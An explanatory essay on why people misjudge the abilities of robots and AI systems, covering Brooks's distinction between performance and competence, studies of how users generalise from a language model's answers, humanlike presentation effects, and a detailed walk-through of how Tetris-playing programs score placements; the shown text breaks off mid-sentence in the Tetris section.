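# Why people misjudge what robots and AI can do: game scores, robot demonstrations and the measurement of general ability

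## What a machine shows, what people conclude and what it can do

People often judge what else a machine can do from one thing they have seen it do, such as winning a game or dancing on a stage. They tend to make this judgment as they would about a person. Philosophers and engineers have warned since the 1960s against concluding too much from a machine's successes.

A humanoid robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing on 26 August 2026, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. A person who could run faster than Bolt could easily pick up a Coke can, but Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that this is "very, very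 difficult" for a robot.

### Three quantities

Performance is what a system did on one task under stated conditions, and those conditions are part of the result. Tiangong Ultra ran on a track, where the surroundings are relatively predictable, and the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. The task did not include stopping. Several runners, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line, and almost all of them left on stretchers.

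Competence is the range of tasks and conditions in which people can rely on a system to succeed. Someone who watches a robot sprint may infer that it can also climb stairs or clear a table. Researchers measure competence by giving the robot such tasks many times and counting its successes. A robot from Physical Intelligence, for example, succeeded in 52% of its attempts at a set of simple manual tasks after the company had trained it on those same tasks.

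The perception gap is the difference between how capable people think a machine is and how capable it proves in tests. People can guess too high or too low. Suppose one viewer expects the Physical Intelligence robot to succeed nine times in ten and another expects two times in ten. Its measured success rate was 52%, so the first guess is 38 percentage points too high and the second is 32 points too low. This comparison is valid only if the guess and the test concern the same tasks under the same conditions, which viewers can rarely learn from a film clip. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, made this complaint about popular robot videos at a conference. She said viewers cannot see how the makers trained the robot or whether it would work outside a controlled setting.

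### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people were confusing performance with competence and "grossly overestimating" machines as a result. His main example was chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher rankings than any human had ever reached. Brooks accepted this but denied that the programs had anything near human competence at chess. They worked by searching a tree of possible moves and scoring the positions at the ends of its branches. The only reason such a program can give for a move is that it leads to a part of the tree where the opponent has worse options.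 A strong human player can explain why a certain type of move is good and teach it to somebody else, whereas a learner can use the program only as a sparring partner.

Brooks added that a chess program does not know that it is playing chess, or what playing is. Testing that claim depends on a theory of knowledge, whereas anyone can test whether a program explains its moves or copes with a change in the rules. Judging whether a program is competent, in the sense of succeeding reliably across tasks, does not require settling what it knows.

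His other example in 2015 was software that labels photographs. A good labelling program described a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy just as a person would. But it could locate the baby in the picture only in a rough, probabilistic way, and Brooks argued that a collage of baby parts could fool it. It was useless for guiding a robot that had to pick the baby up.

Brooks (2017) described the faulty inference in an essay on seven mistakes in predicting the future of AI. When people hear that a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far one flies and whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could answer none of these questions because they only produced labels.

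The Frisbee example is out of date. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, and often images, and produce text, code or commands, now routinely answer questions of that kind. People can still make the same kind of mistake in other cases, but finding where each new system's competence stops requires separate evidence.

The same inference is mostly sound when applied to people, and Brooks gives everyday examples. A traveller who gets confident, sensible directions from a stranger will then ask how to pay on the bus. Parents whose teenager has connected a games console to the home network expect the teenager to manage a new tablet too. A driver who can handle a manual gearbox can handle an automatic, though few would assume that a North American who drives an automatic can drive a manual. These guesses work because human abilities come in groups with a common cause. The traveller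 infers from the good directions that the stranger knows the city, and people who know a city usually know its buses.

A machine can match a person's performance for a different reason. If engineers have built and trained a robot to run, its time over 100 metres is evidence about running on a track and about little else. Someone who knows a town's street map probably also knows the bus fare, because both come from local knowledge, but no such common cause links the robot's sprint to an ability to handle a can.

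People also generalise from failure. Brooks imagines a customer in a large hardware store who asks an employee for an electrical fitting and ends up among the garden tools. The customer will reasonably ask a different employee about bathroom fixtures. By the same reasoning, someone who had only seen a robot drop a drinks can would conclude that it could not run 100 metres at speed, and might be wrong. Brooks uses his cases to explain overestimates, but the same reasoning produces underestimates just as easily, depending largely on which task the observer sees.

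Brooks later made this point a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". He counted language models among the overrated systems because, in his view, they do not reason at all. But their competence depends on which problems they solve and how reliably, whether or not "reasoning" is the right word for how they do it.

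Another of Brooks's laws is that most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence makes up for the system's gaps. A search engine can offer a page of results and leave the choice to the user. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has a handle so that its owner can lift it out when it gets stuck. Some companies hide the person. According to Brooks, remote staff were helping the driverless cars in San Francisco every couple of minutes. An onlooker who credits the car with the whole drive has overestimated it even before generalising from that drive to what else it can do.

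### The first-step fallacy

Brooks's distinction applies to what a machine can do now, but people also misjudge where a line of research will lead. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, had earlier warned about this mistake, which he discussed as the first-step fallacy, a phrase he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A program solves a limited problem, and its makers take this as the first step on a continuous path to their goal. They are assuming that the remaining steps exist and are of the same kind, which the early success does not establish, since a serious obstacle may lie further on. Dreyfus compared the makers to someone who climbs a hill and takes the height gained as assurance that they will reach the sky.

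He had the early decades of AI in mind. A reviewer of one of his books in The New York Review of Books distinguished research that imitated human problem-solving from research that tried to build intelligent machines by whatever means worked, and accepted that small initial successes had led to overconfidence in both. This way of thinking is still common. CNA's *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* quotes a spectator at the Beijing games who compared this year's robots to "healthy newborn babies growing up". The comparison presupposes that the robots will mature as healthy babies do. Their times had improved greatly, from more than 20 seconds in 2025, but a faster sprint doesn't show that robots are closer to being able to do housework.

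Some early work did lead to much stronger programs. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined how a computer might play chess, and in 1959 Arthur Samuel described a program that learned to play checkers. Chess proved much harder than checkers and took decades of work. Brooks attributes the eventual success to faster hardware, which let programs search further ahead. By the early 2000s chess programs could beat any human player, so anyone who had seen Shannon's outline as a first step towards a champion would have been right.

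Backpropagation, a method for adjusting the connections in a network of simple artificial neurons to reduce its errors, is a less clear-cut case. Brooks counts thirty years between it and the deep learning systems that made it famous. During that time, many researchers were sure the method had no future. They were wrong, though Brooks remarks that it would have been no surprise if they had been right. The path was also not continuous, since deep learning needed far more computing power, very large data sets that did not exist at the start, and new scientific ideas.

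The fallacy is to treat an early success as a guarantee. An early success can still be evidence that a method will go further. Dreyfus also claimed that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all, which the comparison with the hill cannot establish. A researcher who dismissed backpropagation because it had stalled made a similar mistake by treating a setback as conclusive.

### Terms for training and testing

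How well a system's success at one task carries over to others depends partly on how the system learned. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, across an enormous range of subjects. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A game-playing program might be rewarded for points scored, and a walking robot for every second it stays upright. The designers choose the reward, and training does not particularly favour abilities that never help to earn it. This is one reason a system can excel at one task and fail at a similar one.

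Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it now faces. It hardly affects chess, because the board and the pieces never change. Brooks contrasts chess with driving, where a car may meet a blizzard, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam. Each event is rare, but there are many kinds. He calls them a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix. Human drivers cope by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A system without such abilities needs training for every case, unless its operators restrict where it works.

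One probable example comes from a shop in Shanghai, where the manufacturer Agibot had six humanoid robots work for 24 hours. Between them they completed 1,730 tasks, according to NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026). When the cleaning robot came upon a full rubbish bin on its route, it left the shop and did not return to its position. Agibot's training data would show whether full bins were new to the robot, but a new employee could have dealt with one without such training.

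Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score measures performance on those tasks under those conditions. To treat it as a measure of competence, researchers also need to argue that the tasks are a fair sample of the ones people care about. A language model's score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model information, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. A model that loses track of a long game in one harness may do well in another that keeps a record of past moves. A poor score can therefore mean that the harness didn't provide something the model needed.

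### Overestimation as an open question

Brooks's law about observers is that people generalise from a single performance to a broad competence, and that the resulting estimate is usually far too high. He supports both claims with well-chosen examples and a career's experience of robots, but his essays contain no study comparing people's expectations of a machine with its test results. Because he set out to explain exaggerated hopes, he would also naturally pick cases of exaggeration.

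Brooks also describes cases in which people underestimated a technology. In 2015 he observed that image labelling had turned out much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years before. The first of the seven mistakes in his 2017 essay rests on the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS, which the United States nearly cancelled several times and which now helps to synchronise the country's electrical grid. These are forecasting errors, and a person can misjudge a technology's future while judging its present abilities correctly. Still, they give no reason to expect people to err in only one direction. Hausman likewise says that people, himself included, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics, which leaves open whether they overestimate or underestimate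 it.

Surveys so far do not all agree on whether laypeople overestimate machines, so the question needs to be tested, separately for software and for robots. A usable test compares people's estimates of how often a particular system would succeed at a particular task with how often it does.

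## How people infer general ability from one performance

People who watch a machine succeed or fail at a task raise or lower their expectations for other tasks they consider similar. Suppose a chatbot gets a chemistry question wrong. A user who thinks metabolism is a related subject will trust it less on metabolism, but will probably trust it as much as before on television comedies. Researchers have studied this process mostly with language models, because they can mark a model's answers and compare the results with what people expected.

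### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formally defined the process as a human generalization function. The function gives a user's belief, between 0 and 1, that a model will correctly answer a question the user has not yet asked, given its answer to one the user has seen. If the user sees no connection between the two questions, the belief does not change.

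To estimate the function, the researchers surveyed people through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model, so participants could not go by a product's reputation. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU supplied 57 tasks, on subjects from mathematics to law, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied 22 that its designers meant to be difficult for language models.

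In a pilot survey, people's estimates did not change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. This counts against a strong reading of Brooks's claim about performance and competence, because people generalise from one right answer only to tasks they think are related.

The researchers wanted more of the pairs that did change people's minds, so they ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would shift people's estimates, and they gave those pairs more weight in the next stage. The main survey produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test they added 492 pairs, asked at least eight people about each, and used the majority response. The full data set has 18,972 examples.

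BERT could often predict whether people would change their estimates. Given one test pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simple statistical model given only whether the earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern, and much of it depends on what the questions are about.

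Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

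### Why a more capable model could do worse

If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some others too, it can never score lower on a fixed exam. In everyday use, users choose what to ask, so there is no fixed exam. Let t(x) be 1 if a model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's exam score is the sum of p(x)t(x), where p(x) is question x's share of the exam. Its score in use is the sum of h(x)t(x), where h(x) is question x's share of the user's requests. h(x) depends on what the user believes about the model.

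Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the first model only arithmetic questions and the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first will make no mistakes and the second will get a third of its answers wrong.

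The researchers then tested how well people's expectations would fit eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They sampled 500 pairs of questions, collected each model's answers, and used BERT to estimate how confident a person who had seen one answer would be that the other was correct. If b is that confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a pair is yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b). The score is higher when the person is confident in a right answer or doubtful of a wrong one, and α sets the weight of wrong answers relative to right ones. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%. The researchers divided each result by the highest score possible for that model, so that perfect expectations would score 1.

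| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and it kept its lead up to the 90% threshold. It had the worst score at the 99% threshold, though the differences there are small. The study also relied on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and nobody in the study chose questions to give to GPT-4.

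"Worse" also has a narrow meaning here. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions that a model got wrong, and dividing by the highest possible score removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, so the score mainly reflects how much people would have doubted the wrong answers. They would have doubted GPT-4's slightly less, probably because GPT-4 more often gets the first question right, and a right answer raises people's confidence in its answers to related questions. A cautious user might still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca, but each of GPT-4's wrong answers would be a little more likely to surprise that user.

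These models were current in early 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's products perform. The problem they illustrate can still arise with a stronger model if it fails on tasks that people, having seen its successes, expect it to get right.

### Jagged ability

In one example from the study, Llama-2 (70B) worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. In another, it kept track of which footballer was playing in which position and then failed on an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, participants had become more confident, after seeing the first answer, that the model would get the second one right.

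Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this does not hold for current AI. She cites tests in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size does not affect the total, which is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse with the added details.

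*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short test usually works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore pick a few questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding would get right. If a machine misunderstands the concept in other ways, it can answer the same questions correctly without having the ability they are meant to test.

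The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models then misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would have misclassified half. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or edit an existing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. A person who gave that explanation would almost certainly be able to find a rhyme. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but an exam written for people does not show whether they do.

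Vafa and colleagues also compared how well people predict the answers of machines and of other people. Participants saw answers from both without knowing which were which, and predicted the human answers more accurately. Since they could not adjust their reasoning to the source, the difference must come from the answers. A person's success on one question was a better guide to their success on the next than a machine's was. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) presents this as a general finding, but the comparison covered only high-school chemistry and one type of logic puzzle.

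*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI ability that varies across tasks in ways users cannot see at first. Even a model with a high average score can then be hard to use well, because its value depends partly on whether users can find the tasks it does reliably. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the surprising failures to human abilities that are weak or missing in current models, such as monitoring one's own thinking. Observers can usually assume that a person who solves a problem has those abilities, and they assume the same of a model.

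### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They call this assumption human projection. In their model, an observer thinks of each agent as having a certain level of ability and each task as having a certain level of difficulty. The observer's idea of how difficult a task is for the AI is a weighted average:

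perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

With λ = 0 the observer judges the AI on its own terms, and with λ = 1 entirely by human standards.

The difficulty of a task affects how much an observer learns from the result. Suppose a strong pupil gets an easy question right 98% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak pupil gets them right 80% and 10% of the time. A wrong answer to the easy question is ten times as likely from the weak pupil, so it is strong evidence of weakness. A wrong answer to the hard question is less than twice as likely from the weak pupil, so it is much weaker evidence. Right answers are more informative on the hard question. This reasoning works for pupils, but it leads to mistaken conclusions about a machine for which the "easy" question is not especially easy.

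The experiments used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. Adults recruited online got 67% of them right, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong however hard people found them, so the share of people who failed a question did not help to predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

Dreyfuss and Raux then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on particular questions, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Neither group knew about the other. When a question was ten percentage points harder for humans, participants predicted a chance of success that was nearly seven points lower for a person and about three points lower for ChatGPT. The drop for ChatGPT should have been close to zero. Participants gave ChatGPT about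 a 90% chance on the questions easiest for humans, which was too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, close to the true figure of 82%. A survey that asked only how good ChatGPT was at mathematics might therefore have found no perception gap, even though people misjudged its performance on both the easy and the hard questions. Participants also seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics, since the most optimistic tenth of those judging humans made almost the same predictions as those judging ChatGPT.

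Participants then saw one of the agent's results and revised their prediction for another question, which was always hard. ChatGPT's successes raised expectations more when the question was hard for humans, and its failures lowered expectations more when the question was easy. The question's difficulty had less effect after failures than after successes.

### Fluent language and the ELIZA effect

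A machine that uses language well gives people another reason to judge it as they would a person. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble those of a person. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what a user typed and turning the user's own words into a question or a prompt to continue. Some users nevertheless responded as though it understood them.

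ELIZA had very little ability behind its replies, but a modern language model can do much of what its fluency suggests. Judging ability by fluency now matters mainly at the limits of a model's competence. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes users who give an assistant vague requests because it seems able to work out what they left unsaid. Mitchell adds that chatbots call themselves "I", and that the term "artificial intelligence" itself encourages comparison with people. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, preferred "complex information processing".

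In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Later researchers have called this a "general intelligence bias", according to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026).

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of removing humanlike features from an AI. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, the researchers described it in neutral terms as a "black box". On questions that people find easy, humans were correct 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard questions, the AI was correct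 66% of the time and humans 23%, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions.

At the end, 34% of participants who saw the human-like version chose the AI for both kinds of question, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. In the human-like group, 55% found the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. The human-like presentation therefore made people rely on the AI too much, even after dozens of results that could have corrected them. The groups were small, and the two versions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the language alone.

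People's judgments of a system can depend on how others describe it, as well as on how it talks. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion version changed which mental capacities people thought the models had.

### A human shape

A robot's humanlike body can lead viewers to compare it with a person, even if it doesn't speak. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, 2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do "all the things that a person who can dance could do", whereas they may just think a robot arm making the same movements looks "cool". If he is right, the inference depends on the robot's shape as well as on the dance.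 Hurst also said that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. His own company makes humanoid robots, so he knows the industry well but also competes with some of the firms he is criticising.

A household task can have a similar effect. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs reports that Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, called the step from videos of robots doing laundry to a butler who can do everything "a big extrapolation". A person who can do the laundry today can do it again next week, but a robot that has done a job once may not be able to do it reliably. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years.

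Remarks like these come from professional experience, and testing them requires asking people what they think a robot can do before and after they see it work. Takanori Komatsu and his colleagues introduced the term "adaptation gap" for the difference between the abilities a user expects beforehand and those the user perceives afterwards. A user who expected too much ends up disappointed, and expressive behaviour may make the disappointment worse. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, report that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. Such suspicion could lead people to avoid a robot even for tasks it does well, though it is not the same as a low estimate of the robot's ability.

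### Underestimation after an easy failure

The same reasoning makes people underestimate a machine when they see it fail at something that humans find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, but it sometimes misreads a question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or advice on baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

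The researchers showed current and expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that is usually helpful, had failed. About 450 parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and about 450 saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. Confidence in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the strange mistakes. When the parents could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others. Few went on to use it, but the rate was again higher after the reasonable mistakes (3.3% against 1.3%).

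Low expectations can also affect how people use a system. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a study of people using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Some users believed they had to break a task into steps and assign the steps one at a time. The agents treated the first step as the whole task, which left these users stuck.

A more recent experiment found little sign that failures on easy tasks reduce reliance on AI more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

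More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did find a small effect of this kind in a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, so the bias may affect what people say about AI more than what they will pay for.

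Participants in this study had more evidence than those who saw a single answer from ChatGPT. They watched ten attempts at closely related tasks, ordered so that any pattern was easy to notice, and then saw a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can work with a tool whose strengths differ from a human's if they can see clearly where it fails. Their example is the pocket calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People don't expect it to, and they use it without hesitation.

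## How a simple program clears millions of lines in Tetris

Tetris, a video game about stacking falling pieces, is a useful example because one of the best-known programs that play it chooses its moves with a single line of arithmetic. Readers can follow the whole calculation and then judge what the program's score is evidence of.

### The game as a decision problem

Alexey Pajitnov created Tetris in the Soviet Union in 1984. Pieces fall one at a time into a grid 10 cells wide and 20 high. Each piece has four cells and one of seven shapes, which players name after the letters they resemble: I, O, T, L, J, S and Z. The player can rotate a piece and move it sideways until it comes to rest. A full row disappears and the rows above it move down. The game ends when the pile leaves no room for the next piece.

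*The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017) reviews twenty years of Tetris programs. In the version most researchers use, the state of the game is the grid and the shape of the falling piece. The program chooses a rotation and a column for the piece and gets one point for every row it clears. Speed doesn't matter, because the game waits for the program's decision.

Each of the 200 cells is either full or empty, so there are 2^200 possible grids. Any of the seven pieces may be falling, which gives the game about 7 × 2^200 states, roughly a 1 followed by 61 zeros. This count includes some grids that never occur, such as those with a full row. No computer could store the best move for every state, and a player almost never sees the same state twice.

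Finding the placements that clear the most rows is hard even for a player who knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves large cases quickly. No player can keep a game going forever either, because a random generator will eventually produce a sequence, such as a long run of S and Z pieces, that ends the game however well the player places them.

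A single turn is a much smaller problem. The square O piece looks the same in every rotation, so it has nine placements across ten columns. The I, S and Z pieces have two orientations and 17 placements each, while the T, L and J pieces have four orientations and 34 placements each. The median is 17, the figure Algorta and Şimşek give. A computer can try 17 placements on a copy of the grid in a tiny fraction of a second.

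### Dellacherie's rule

*Building Controllers for Tetris* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) describes how such programs play. The program tries each placement of the current piece on a copy of the grid and calculates a few numbers, called features, that describe the resulting grid. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and plays the placement with the highest total. It does not plan beyond the current piece, and it carries over only the grid from one turn to the next.

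Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average Tetris player, chose six features and set their weights by trial and error. His rule is:

score = −4 × holes − cumulative wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

| Feature | What the program counts |
|---|---|
| Holes | Empty cells with at least one full cell above them in the same column |
| Cumulative wells | A well is a vertical run of empty cells, open from above, with full cells on both sides. A well of depth 1 adds 1, depth 2 adds 1 + 2, depth 3 adds 1 + 2 + 3, and so on |
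| Row transitions | Changes from full to empty or from empty to full, reading each row from end to end |
| Column transitions | The same changes, reading each column from top to bottom |
| Landing height | The height at which the piece comes to rest |
| Eroded cells | The number of rows the piece clears, multiplied by the number of its own cells in those rows |

Most of these features indicate future trouble. The player can't fill a hole until the cells above it are cleared. Only an I piece fits a deep well properly, and one may not arrive in time. The two transition counts are higher for a ragged pile than for a solid one.

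Suppose a flat I piece can go in two places. The counts here are made up for illustration. In placement A, the piece lands at height 4 and clears nothing. It leaves no holes, a cumulative well count of 1, 20 row transitions and 12 column transitions. In placement B, the piece lands at height 3 and all four of its cells help complete one row, giving 1 × 4 = 4 eroded cells. There are no wells and still 20 row transitions, but the piece covers two empty cells and the column transitions rise to 14.

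A: −(4 × 0) − 1 − 20 − 12 − 4 + 0 = −37

B: −(4 × 2) − 0 − 20 − 14 − 3 + 4 = −41

The program picks A, although B would have earned a point at once. This choice depends on the weight that Dellacherie gave to holes. If the penalty for each hole were 2 instead of 4, the placements would tie, and with any smaller penalty the program would pick B. Some penalty for future trouble is essential. According to an early study that Thiery and Scherrer cite, a program that always took the placement with the highest immediate reward would usually score nothing.

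A person who passes up an easy row to keep the pile tidy is thinking ahead. Dellacherie's program makes the same choice by subtracting penalties from a score, because Dellacherie did the thinking when he decided that holes were bad and how much to penalize them.

The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Algorta and Şimşek describe earlier work that discarded a placement if another was at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. This cut the median number of candidates from 17 to 3. Using the features' order of importance as well cut it to 1. So a player who knows which features matter, and in what order, typically has very little left to decide.

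Over 56 games, Dellacherie's program cleared an average of about 660,000 lines.

### From 30 lines to 51 million

The average scores in Algorta and Şimşek's review rise enormously over 17 years. All the programs in this table chose moves using the current piece, without information about the next one.

| Year | How the program got its weights | Grid height | Lines cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Reinforcement learning, 2 features | 16 | about 30 |
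| 1996 | Reinforcement learning, 21 features | 19 | about 2,800 |
| 2003 | By hand (Dellacherie), 6 features | 20 | 660,000 |
| 2006 | Cross-entropy method | 20 | about 350,000 |
| 2009 | Cross-entropy method, improved features | 20 | 35 million |
| 2013 | Reinforcement learning | 20 | 51 million |

The early learning programs tried to estimate how many more lines they would clear from any given state. For years, none averaged more than a few thousand lines. Thiery and Scherrer suggest that the future score was probably too hard to estimate with a weighted sum of features.

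The cross-entropy method skips that estimate and searches directly for weights that produce high scores. Szita and Lőrincz applied it to Tetris in 2006. Their program drew 100 random sets of weights and played one game with each. It kept the ten sets with the best scores, calculated their average and spread, and drew the next 100 sets from around that average, repeating the process for many rounds. Because such a search can settle too early on mediocre weights, they also tried widening the spread slightly in every round, which researchers call adding noise.

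Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, repeated the experiment ten times for each setting. Without noise, the final programs averaged between 100 and 3,000 lines. With constant noise, every run reached between 100,000 and 200,000. The features and the game were the same, so a single setting in the search changed the score by a factor of at least 30.

They then kept the method but replaced Szita and Lőrincz's 21 features, most of which recorded column heights and the differences between neighbouring columns, with Dellacherie's six and two new ones. One of the new features measured how many full cells lay on top of each hole, and the other counted the rows that contained a hole. The average rose to 35 million lines, about a hundred times the 2006 result. A computer had tuned the weights both times, and most of the gain came from people choosing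 better features to describe the grid.

In 2013 Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer reported in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* that a program trained with a form of reinforcement learning had cleared 51 million lines. The program took a sample of positions, tried different placements in each and played on for a while. It then adjusted its weights to choose the placements that had turned out well. The sample came from games played by Thiery and Scherrer's program, so the new program learned from positions that a strong player had reached.

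*Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reprints the nine weights behind the 51 million lines. Surprisingly, the weight for holes is positive (+2.03), but each row with at least one hole subtracts 9.48 from the total, and each column transition subtracts 6.32. A new hole normally adds transitions and may put a hole in a row that had none, so it still lowers the total, though by less if the row already has a hole. The weights work only in combination, so the positive weight doesn't mean that the program favours holes.

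### Why the scores are hard to compare

The 2009 program's score in the table is 53 times Dellacherie's, mostly because the rules were different. Dellacherie's program played the original game, in which a piece appears inside the grid and needs room to turn and move sideways. Most researchers use a simplified game in which the program drops the piece straight into its final column, as though there were always free space above. This makes the game easier because the program can also use the top rows.

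Thiery and Scherrer ran the comparison under both sets of rules:

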